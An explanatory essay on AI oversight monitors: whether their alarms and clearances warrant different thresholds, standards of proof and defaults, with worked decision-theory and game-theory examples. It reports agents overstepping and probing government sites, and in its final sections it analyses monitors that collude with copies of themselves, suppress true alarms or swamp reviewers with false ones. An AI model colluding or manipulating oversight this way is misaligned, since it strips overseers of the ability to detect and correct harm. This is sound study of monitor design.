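# Should reassuring and alarming reports from AI monitors be handled differently?

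## What do AI monitors report, and what would it mean to treat their reports differently?

AI monitoring is the use of automated systems to watch other AI systems at work. Demand for it has grown with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as produce text. An agent can run commands on a computer, edit files and work for hours, and no company employs enough people to read everything its agents do. Developers therefore use a second system, often another language model, to read the agent's activity and produce a short report. In the simplest case, the report is a yes or a no. A person then decides what response the report justifies, either case by case or by writing a rule in advance.

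An AI monitor can raise an alarm, which reports that something looks dangerous, or issue a clearance, which reports that the monitor examined something and it looks safe. Whether the two deserve the same treatment is an open question, because they may differ in how much harm a mistake does, how reliable they are and what the reporter stands to gain. On reliability, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, recommends reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of trouble. But it warns that when the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, such reading can catch some misbehaviour and still "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". An objection to treating the two reports differently is that both come from the same monitor, often from the same score, so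 anyone who believes its alarms should explain why they don't believe its clearances.

### What monitors and evaluators read, and what they report

A monitor works while the system it watches is in use. For example, a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's internal incident log. It explains that a monitor that checks each command before it runs should block this one because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

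The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to let an action through. The monitor first makes a quick decision about whether to block the action. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons at length before making a final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026.

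A chain-of-thought monitor, as Korbak and colleagues define it, reads the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. Their definition leaves the next step open, so a developer might block the response, replace it with a safer action or have someone look more closely.

An evaluator, either a person or an automated system, tests a model and gives a verdict on the model as a whole, usually before release. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a typical case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and two earlier models for comparison. In 297 invented scenarios, each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company. Language-model graders and human reviewers then searched the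 transcripts for sabotage.

The verdict was partly reassuring because no model sabotaged research unprompted. More worryingly, when the testers placed a model partway through a sabotage attempt that another model had begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% and 4% for the two earlier models and 0% for Opus 4.7.

Evaluators, like monitors, can miss things. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff using a long-running model internally ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

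The absence of an alarm should be treated separately from a report that an action is safe, because the monitor may not have looked at the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent can read files, and edit files inside its project, without the monitor checking, so these actions are neither flagged nor cleared. The gap can be much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run or other model use that involved tools.

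### From a score to an alarm

Many monitors first give a number. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reads the history of an agent that must not share a protected value and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The prompt defines 0 as not breaking the operator's rule at all and 10 as very likely breaking it. A score of 6 on such a scale does not mean there is a 60% chance that the agent is breaking the rule.

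Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a monitor's scores into reports. If four sessions score 2, 4, 6 and 9, a threshold of 5 produces alarms for the sessions that scored 6 and 9 and clearances for the other two. Lowering the threshold to 3 produces an alarm for the session that scored 4 as well, although neither the session nor its score has changed.

Some systems use two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to detect people asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it watches, so it needs very little compute. In one design, the system clears a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and raises an alarm if the score is at or above the upper one. It sends anything in between to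 a full language model, which uses far more compute per request. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a report to a more compute-intensive check, to a human reviewer or to someone with the power to stop the activity.

However the system arrives at its report, the report is right or wrong in one of four ways.

| | The behaviour is harmful | The behaviour is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor raises an alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
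| **The monitor gives a clearance** | Miss | Correct clearance |

Two rates describe how often a monitor goes wrong. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it clears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both differ from the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Pushing one error rate down usually pushes the other up, and the two passes of Claude Code's monitor give a measured example. Anthropic ran them on 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The fast first pass alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With the slower second pass added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (Fifty-two cases is a small sample, so the miss rates are rough.)

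A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. Anthropic's rates are per action, and a session can contain hundreds of actions. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm.

### A hundred thousand sessions

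In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor reads every session in full and gives one report on each. It flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **Clearances** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

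The two detection rates are realistic, if a little generous. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to test monitors. In some of the transcripts, the agent cheated on its task or deliberately underperformed. On the transcripts that people had checked by hand, the best monitors caught between 80% and 90% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR cautions that most of its examples of deliberate underperformance came from models told to behave that way, and that these examples are often obvious. The same monitor might well catch a subtler agent less often.

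The 0.1% base rate is an assumption with no such backing. MALT can't supply a base rate because METR went looking for bad runs, so their proportion in the dataset is little evidence of how common they are. In practice, the company also can't see the table's columns. It sees only 5,085 alarms and 94,915 clearances, and has to work out the rest.

### Five things "asymmetric" can mean

People who say that alarms and clearances need different handling can mean at least five different things by it.

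Treating the reports differently may mean setting the monitor's threshold to favour alarms or clearances, and developers do both. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on several sets of test prompts. They gave a weight of 50 to a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to a miss rate, and only 2 to a false-alarm rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Their threshold therefore strongly favours avoiding false alarms for ordinary users. The first pass of Claude Code's monitor favours alarms instead, since it is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Developers can thus set this preference through the wording of a prompt as well as through a number. Which way a threshold should lean depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

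People can also apply different standards of proof to different reports. The threshold determines which report the monitor gives, while the standard of proof determines how sure the recipient must be before accepting the report and acting on it. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 requires more proof to dismiss an alarm than to raise one. If the company's monitoring finds a "likely" violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get a page. They can dismiss the alarm only if they determine "conclusively" that it is false. The standard of proof is also distinct from the strength of the evidence a report provides. The usual measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is when the behaviour is harmful than when it is harmless.

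Alarms can also get more checking than clearances. In Claude Code, the slower second pass runs only on actions that the first pass flagged for blocking, so actions the first pass clears go ahead without a second check. Similarly, in UK AISI's sabotage tests, the automated judge reported some unprompted sabotage, but staff reviewed those cases by hand and attributed them to errors by the judge, so the final count was zero. In the 100,000-session example, a company that opened every alarm and no clearance would read 5,085 sessions and see none of the 10 misses.

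A rule can also set a different default, which is the action taken if nobody resolves the report in time. OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to settle the matter and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A clearance normally has the opposite default, so the work continues. Defaults matter most when no one is there to answer. Claude Code can run without a screen or a user, and in that mode the system shuts down a session after too many blocks because there is no user to consult.

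The last option is to reward the monitor differently for reassuring and alarming reports. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A developer who trains a monitor this way has to assign a number to every cell of the table of errors. They might give one point for any correct report, take one away for a false alarm and take ten away for a miss. Unlike a threshold, which is applied to a score the monitor has already produced, the reward affects how the monitor learns to produce scores. The choice of reward matters even more if the monitor is strategic, meaning that its reports depend on its goals as well as its observations.

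One can accept some of these and reject others. Kramár and colleagues tried a version of their system that combined a lopsided threshold with even-handed checking. It sent the larger model every request that scored within a fixed distance of the threshold, on either side. They found they could do better by setting the two edges separately. Someone who thinks the same standard of proof should apply to both reports could still want the work to pause while an alarm is unresolved, because a pause is easy to undo. They could also refuse to give a monitor extra reward for alarms, for fear that it would learn to raise them without cause.

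## Do the costs of the two errors justify different rules?

Suppose the monitor honestly reports what it finds and has no stake in what happens next. Its alarms and clearances could still call for different treatment, because stopping a harmless session usually does much less damage than letting a harmful one run. Decision theory has a standard way to turn that difference into a rule.

### When intervening is worth the cost

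Let C_fa be the cost of intervening needlessly and C_miss the cost of letting harm proceed. Someone who has just read a report thinks that the session is harmful with probability p. If they intervene, they waste C_fa whenever the session was harmless, so their expected cost (the average over many such cases) is (1 − p) × C_fa. If they let the session run, their expected cost is p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

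p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa,

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance that something is wrong. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also lets the cost of approving a fraudulent payment grow with its size. A company could likewise set a lower threshold for an agent that can delete customer data than for one that can only read public web pages.

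The formula assigns zero cost to correct decisions, so C_miss has to mean the damage that stopping the session would have prevented. If an agent has already leaked the data by the time the alarm arrives, C_miss may be small however bad the leak was. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated robots. A robot that failed at its task kept trying until it ran out of time, so stopping it early saved only time, while a false alarm meant a reset and a fresh attempt. Under those costs, acting on the alarms of even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately was worse than never intervening once its false-alarm rate exceeded a threshold of 2.0% to 3.3%.

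### From a report to a probability

The rule needs a probability of harm, which we can calculate from the monitor's yes or no using Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest with odds. The odds of harm after a report are the odds before it multiplied by the report's likelihood ratio.

In the 100,000-session example, the odds of harm start at 1 to 999. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%. This matches the table of sessions, where 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true. A clearance is about a tenth as likely from a harmful session as from a harmless one, so it lowers the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

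So 98% of the alarms from a fairly good monitor are false. This is the base-rate effect. When harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, false alarms on even a small share of the harmless cases can far outnumber all the harmful ones. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. In Axelsson's illustration, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

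The effect makes it risky to apply a monitor's track record in one setting to another. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on agent runs in which 8.1% of the agents had gone rogue. A language-model monitor caught 95.4% of the rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, rates close to those of the monitor in the example. In that test, 60% of its alarms were true. If only 0.1% of the agents had gone rogue, a monitor with the same error rates would have been right in only 1.7% of its alarms.

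### Three cost ratios

Whether a 1.8% chance of harm is enough to stop a session depends on the costs of the two errors. The table gives the total cost of three policies over the 100,000 sessions, where one needless stop costs 1.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold for stopping | Never stop | Stop flagged sessions | Stop every session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 2,000 | 5,195 | 99,900 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 50,000 | 9,995 | 99,900 |
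| 20,000 | 0.005% | 2,000,000 | 204,995 | 99,900 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, neither a reassuring nor an alarming report justifies stopping a session. The company would do better to ignore its monitor than to stop every session it flags. Stopping flagged sessions would become worthwhile if the monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to below 1.8% and it still caught 90% of harmful sessions.

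At a ratio of 500, it is best to stop after an alarm but not after a clearance. People usually have this case in mind when they say the two reports need different handling. The same decisions are best for any ratio between about 56 and 9,490.

At 20,000 times, even a cleared session is too risky to leave alone. Its 0.01% chance of harm carries an expected cost of about 2.1 needless stops, so stopping every session would be cheaper than trusting the clearances. But a company that stops every session has no use for agents, and it would look for a cheaper way to check them. Suppose that a second check costs a hundredth of a needless stop, catches 90% of the harmful sessions that the monitor missed and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Running it on a cleared session brings the expected cost down from 2.1 to about 0.23. (The 90% is optimistic if the second check tends to overlook the same things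 as the first.)

When the stakes are very high or very low, reassuring and alarming reports therefore lead to the same response, so a difference in the costs of the two errors doesn't automatically justify different treatment.

Checking and stopping also need separate thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a medical paper, considers doctors who can leave a patient alone, order a test or start treatment. It sets one probability at which testing becomes worthwhile and a second at which the doctor should treat without testing. In the company's case, an alarm can justify a second check even when it doesn't justify stopping the session. If a miss costs 20, letting a flagged session run has an expected cost of 0.35, and the same second check reduces that to about 0.06. For a cleared session, the check would cost more than the entire risk it was meant to reduce.

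How accurate a monitor has to be also depends on how much harm each error does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, required that at least 70% of a model's flags be right at a base rate of 8%, and that it miss no more than 25% of the unethical cases. No model met both targets. But if a flag only triggers a stop, requiring 70% of flags to be right before acting on them makes sense only when a miss does less than half as much harm as a false alarm. When a miss does 500 times as much harm, flags that are right 1% of the time are good enough to act on.

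### When nobody can price the errors

A company can estimate what an hour of lost work costs, but it will struggle to put a price on leaked medical records or help with building a weapon. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) note in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning such costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and they describe an alternative that doesn't require them, in which the user caps one error rate, say at 5%, and then minimizes the other.

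The idea comes from the statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on learning whether any single hypothesis was true. They compared the choice between the two errors to a court's choice between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one, which depends on considerations such as the punishment and the danger that released criminals pose. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

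*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses the example of cancer diagnosis, where the cap goes on the worse error, telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Research on AI monitors often caps false alarms instead. METR reported how much its monitors caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) has methods for limiting either error but concentrates on false alarms. This is practical because harmless examples are easy to collect and reviewers have limited time, but it puts the firm guarantee on what is usually the less harmful error.

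Capping one error rate can also increase the total. In a textbook-style example from *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015), capping one error rate at 5% raises the other to 36%. If the two errors are equally bad, it would be better to set both rates at about 16%, which lowers their sum from 41% to 32%.

A cap also doesn't always hold in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% for monitors of a tool-using agent, but the rate on new test cases was between 18.7% and 20.0%. At a threshold meant for 5%, one monitor that ranked cases well by risk caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao also calculated that certifying a 5% cap with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless examples, but one of the test settings had only 23.

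A rule can imply a cost ratio even if nobody states one. Feng and colleagues show that the best rule under a cap is again to act above some probability of harm, and every such probability corresponds to a cost ratio. They also mention that when the costs are unknown, the ratio can be set by how rare harmful cases are. With 999 harmless sessions for each harmful one, a miss would count as 999 false alarms. The threshold then equals the base rate, so any alarm that carries information justifies stopping and no clearance does. However, this method doesn't account for how bad the harm is.

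Another option is to let the monitor abstain. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a method that leaves some cases undecided to limit both error rates among the rest. Someone then has to decide how to handle the undecided cases.

### Pausing is cheaper to get wrong than deleting

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* distinguishes between sending one of an agent's calls to a reviewer and halting the agent, which needs a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold catches fewer leaks in time. Of the runs that leaked a secret, it caught only 26% by the time of the first leak.

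Whether a response can be reversed makes an even larger difference. Suppose that after an alarm, the probability that a model is dangerous is 1.8%, and that leaving a dangerous model in use would cost 500 times as much as a needless pause. The threshold for pausing is 0.2%, so the company should pause. If it deleted the model and the model turned out to be harmless, it would have to train it again, which might cost as much as 1,000 needless pauses. The threshold for deleting the model instead of leaving it in use is therefore 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%. To raise the probability from 1.8% to 67%, an investigation would have to find evidence about 110 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

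A pause also gives people time for that investigation. Economists call the value of what one learns by putting off an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while waiting keeps both options open until people know more about what the forest is worth. Decision-makers still choose by expected value, but they count waiting as one of the options. Waiting is worth something only if people learn from it, so someone has to investigate during the pause.

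Alarms do not always call for the reversible act, nor clearances for carrying on. The OECD chapter notes that waiting can do irreversible harm, as when the climate warms while governments gather evidence. If an agent deletes the wrong branches from a shared server after a clearance, the deletion is hard to undo, and the pause that would have prevented it might have taken a minute. But a pause halfway through moving a database could leave it broken. Company-wide pauses have drawbacks too, though they are clearly repeatable. OpenAI halted training in September 2026, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to do so again.

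### Does anyone need a separate principle of caution?

The formula uses only a probability and the costs of the two errors, whether the probability came from an alarm or a clearance. When a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the formula favors stopping the flagged session and letting the cleared one run. Someone could therefore accept everything so far and still deny that the two reports need different rules. They could argue that it is enough to always choose the action with the lowest expected cost, since this rule already leads to different treatment when the probabilities and costs justify it.

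In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that the simple version of the precautionary principle, which assumes the worst about anything not yet proved safe, ignores useful evidence. Suppose two new pesticides have one early study each, and the first looks very likely to cause cancer while the second shows no sign of it. Assuming the worst about both means restricting them equally, despite the different findings. A company that treated every session as harmful until proved safe would make the same mistake. If a miss costs 500, it would pay ten times as much as a company that stopped only the flagged sessions. Tomasik still favours going slowly with transformative technology, but on expected-value grounds, because a technology that works will still be available later and a disaster may be permanent.

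I think the objection is right about the logic.

 The replies to it mostly concern the numbers that people put into the formula.

One objection is that nobody knows those numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* warns that inventing probabilities where none are available creates an "illusion of control". Uncertainty about the costs matters less than uncertainty about the base rate, because any ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm between about 56 and 9,490 leads to the same decisions. The base rate is harder to deal with, since harmful sessions that the monitor clears may never be discovered. If one session in 10,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000, an alarm justifies stopping only when a miss costs more than about 556 times as much as a false alarm, so a company that puts the ratio at 500 should let flagged sessions run.

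Some philosophers would ignore probabilities in such cases and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner's careful version of this rule, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies only if the threat is realistic, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes and the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum. A company whose income depends on agents cares a great deal about those gains, so the rule hardly fits an ordinary coding session, though it fits better where the worst case is a catastrophe.

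A second difficulty with catastrophes is that losses may be fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 misses each cause a loss of 20 and the other causes a loss of a million. The average loss is then about 1,020, which is enough to justify stopping on an alarm. But a company that has seen 50 misses has a 95% chance of never having had a million-sized loss. Without one, it would estimate the average loss at 20 and ignore its alarms. Expected value would give the right answer if the company knew about the tail, but the company is unlikely to learn about it from experience.

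The strongest reply is that the right threshold depends on whose costs are counted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument about climate change that nearly all the benefits of running the risk go to those who take it, while others bear the harm. Suppose a false alarm costs an AI company 1, and a miss costs the company 20 and people outside it another 480. If the company counts only its own costs, it will stop a flagged session when the probability of harm exceeds 4.8%. If it counts everyone's, the threshold is 0.2%. For a session between the two thresholds, the company could calculate its own costs correctly and still let the session run when it should stop it.

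*What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* (Persson, 2016) lists conditions that justify extra precaution. The formula's costs already include two of them, irreversible effects and misses that are worse than false alarms. The formula doesn't cover a third, values that people systematically underestimate, which is a reason to distrust the costs that a decision-maker writes down. That supports correcting for this known bias by fixing a cautious threshold in advance or having an outsider set it.

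A correction can go too far, though, because false alarms can also do serious harm. Some of the sessions a company might stop are doing safety work, such as testing a defence or looking for flaws in a new model before its release. This work may also set off more than its share of alarms, since testing a model for sabotage involves handling examples of sabotage. If needlessly stopping such a session does ten times as much harm as needlessly stopping an ordinary one, a miss that was 500 times as harmful as a false alarm is now only 50 times as harmful. An alarm justifies stopping a session only when that ratio is at least 56. The company should therefore let the session run while someone takes a closer look, although a cautious rule that counted only the harm from misses would stop it.

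## If a monitor has interests of its own, which of its reports should be believed?

The calculations so far assumed a monitor with no stake in what happens after it reports. A strategic monitor has a stake. Saying that it "wants" something means only that its reports shift with their expected consequences, and implies nothing about feelings. Whether to trust its alarms or its clearances depends mostly on which kind of report it is biased toward.

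### Which way might a monitor lean?

A monitor could have several reasons to clear a session it has recognised as harmful. The agent may be a copy of the monitor, and an alarm might lead the company to shut the copy down or retrain it. The monitor and the agent may share a goal that the session advances. Or the monitor may be protecting itself, if the company tends to replace monitors that interrupt too much work. Suppressing an alarm to benefit the agent is collusion. It doesn't require the two systems to exchange messages, since two copies of one model may each be able to predict what the other will do.

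A monitor may also have reasons to raise an alarm about a harmless session. It could do so to discredit a rival model or to halt work that threatens the monitor itself. If its developer rewarded it for flags during training, it may flag whatever it can. It might also raise false alarms to wear reviewers down, because someone who has dismissed a hundred of them is more likely to dismiss the next true one. A monitor that was protecting an agent could have this last motive too, so many false alarms don't prove that a monitor is hostile to the agents it watches.

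Whether current models act on such motives is a question for experiments. The theory only needs a direction and a strength for the bias.

### When nobody can check the report

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't verify it. A bare suspicion score is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their preferences differ, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

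*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, works through a simple version that fits a monitor well. Suppose that a session's safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 (certainly dangerous) to 1 (harmless), and that only the monitor can see it. The company wants to give the agent an amount of freedom equal to the session's safety. The monitor would like the agent to have 0.1 more than that.

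If the company believed exact numbers, a monitor that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The company would learn to subtract 0.1, the monitor would then add 0.2, and the company could soon learn nothing from the numbers. But it can still rely on a coarser report. If the monitor says only "dangerous" for anything below 0.3 and "safe" for anything above, the company responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A monitor that sees exactly 0.3 wants the company to respond with 0.4, which is equally far from both. If it sees less than 0.3 it prefers 0.15, and if it sees more it prefers 0.65, so it gains nothing by lying.

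So a report of "dangerous" places the truth within less than a third of the scale, and a report of "safe" places it somewhere in the rest. In this version of the model, each range is wider than the one before it by four times the bias, so reports against the monitor's bias are always more precise. With a bias of 0.05, the scale divides into three ranges (0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1). With a bias of 0.25 or more, the monitor can't convey anything.

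This pattern depends on the sender already knowing the truth. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the sender chooses what to learn, at a cost, and its reports in the direction of its bias can then be more precise than its reports against it. A monitor that chooses which files to open is closer to Pei's sender than to Crawford and Sobel's.

The model also lets the company choose any amount of freedom, but in practice a company can often only stop a session or let it run, which makes the problem worse. Wolitzky points out that if the sender prefers the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, no message carries any information. A monitor that wanted every session to continue, however harmful, would send whichever message kept it going. Its alarms are informative only if it also cares about preventing some of the harm or has something to lose by lying.

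### Why a warning from a friend carries weight

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985), a paper about political advice, argues that a biased adviser who shares some of the decision-maker's concerns can be more useful than a neutral one. As Myers summarises the argument in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision-maker to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

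*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds a yes-or-no model on Calvert's. Putting numbers into it shows why a no is stronger evidence against a project when it comes from an adviser who favours the project. Suppose the project's benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and only the adviser knows it. A neutral adviser says no whenever the benefit is below 0, so the average benefit after a no is −5. An adviser who likes the project enough to add 6 to its value says no only when the benefit is below −6, so the average after a no is −8.

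Now suppose the decision-maker also adds 6. After the neutral adviser's no, the project still looks worth 1, so the decision-maker goes ahead. After the biased adviser's no, it looks worth −2, so the decision-maker drops it. Only the biased adviser's warnings can change the decision. But the biased adviser's yes is weaker evidence for the project, because it implies an average benefit of 2 rather than the 5 implied by the neutral adviser's yes. Letterie and Swank find that the best adviser for someone who only wants information has exactly the same bias as that person.

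American courts use a similar idea for hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. They normally exclude hearsay, but *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

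The exception covers only the parts of a confession that actually damage the speaker, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. Blaming Williamson may have helped Harris, since minor participants often get shorter sentences. An admission can also make the lies around it more persuasive.

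A company should therefore divide up a monitor's report in the same way. If a monitor reports that a copy of itself broke a minor rule but that the rest of the session was fine, only the admission is against its interest. If it adds that the copy broke the rule because a rival model misled it, that accusation deserves no extra trust either. The court's reasoning also assumes that everyone knows what a suspect wants to avoid, such as prison. People know far less about what an AI model would try to avoid.

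### Four monitors

Likelihood ratios can show how much a bias changes how strongly each report counts as evidence. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of harm unchanged. The table compares the honest monitor from the 100,000-session example with three biased ones, again assuming one harmful session in every 1,000.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Ratio for an alarm | Ratio for a clearance | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm after a clearance |
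|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.105 | 1.8% | 0.011% |
| Suppresses half its true alarms | 45% | 5% | 9 | 0.58 | 0.9% | 0.058% |
| Reluctant to raise any alarm | 45% | 0.1% | 450 | 0.55 | 31% | 0.055% |
| Gains from alarms | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.19% | 0.010% |

The second and third monitors both lean towards clearing sessions, and both miss 55 of the 100 harmful ones. But an alarm from the second is half as strong as an alarm from an honest monitor, while an alarm from the third is 25 times as strong as an honest one. The difference comes entirely from how often they raise false alarms on harmless sessions. The second monitor still raises 4,995 false alarms. This could happen if an agent marked its sabotage in a way only the monitor recognised, and the monitor ignored those sessions but judged the others as before. The third monitor raises an alarm only when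 the evidence is overwhelming, which cuts its false alarms to about 100.

Reluctance thus makes an alarm more credible only if it suppresses false alarms more than true ones. If a monitor dropped half of its alarms at random, the ratio would stay at 18. The advisers in Letterie and Swank's model are always more convincing when they advise against their bias, but they know the project's true benefit and never raise a warning by mistake. Monitors do make such mistakes, so a company needs to know a monitor's false-alarm rate, as well as its bias, to infer that its alarms are especially trustworthy.

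A monitor can be a poor choice even if its alarms are very credible. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, acting on the reluctant monitor's alarms leads to a total loss of about 27,600, compared with 9,995 for the honest monitor's, because the reluctant monitor misses so many harmful sessions.

When a miss costs only 20, the reluctant monitor becomes more useful than the honest one. Its alarms are still strong enough to act on, at a cost of about 1,200, while the company does best to ignore the honest monitor's alarms, at a cost of 2,000. This is Calvert's point in another form, since a company that is strongly inclined to let sessions run learns more from a monitor with the same inclination. The company can also get this benefit from an honest monitor that provides a score, by raising the threshold for an alarm.

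The fourth monitor reverses the asymmetry. Its alarms barely double the odds of harm, which leaves the chance of harm just below the 0.2% that would justify stopping at a cost ratio of 500. Its clearances cut the odds tenfold, so they are much stronger evidence than its alarms. However, they are hardly stronger than the honest monitor's clearances, even though they go against the fourth monitor's interest. A clearance gains much credibility only if the monitor is so eager to raise alarms that it misses almost no harmful sessions. If it flagged 99.9% of harmful sessions and half of the harmless ones, a clearance would multiply the odds of harm by 0.002, and someone who received one could be very confident in it.

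*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so that it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A signal is good news if it becomes more probable as the truth gets better, and bad news if it becomes less probable. Suppose a monitor never flags real harm but misfires on 5% of harmless sessions. It clears 100% of harmful sessions and 95% of harmless ones, a ratio of 1.05, so its clearances are very slightly bad news. Its alarms are all false, so neither kind of report is useful for finding harm. A monitor that conceals half the harmful sessions can also make its reports useless by flooding reviewers with false alarms. If it flags 45% of harmful sessions and 45% of harmless ones, the ratios for its alarms and its clearances are both exactly 1, which makes both neutral.

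These definitions also limit how differently anyone can treat the two reports. If a monitor gives either an alarm or a clearance on every session, and harmful sessions are more likely to set off an alarm, then they must be less likely to receive a clearance. Anyone who trusts the monitor's alarms must therefore give its clearances some weight, though that weight can be very small. The reluctant monitor's alarm multiplies the odds by 450, while its clearance cuts them by slightly less than half.

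### When the company doesn't know the motive

The table assumes that the company knows which monitor it has. In practice it might only have suspicions, and different suspicions damage different reports.

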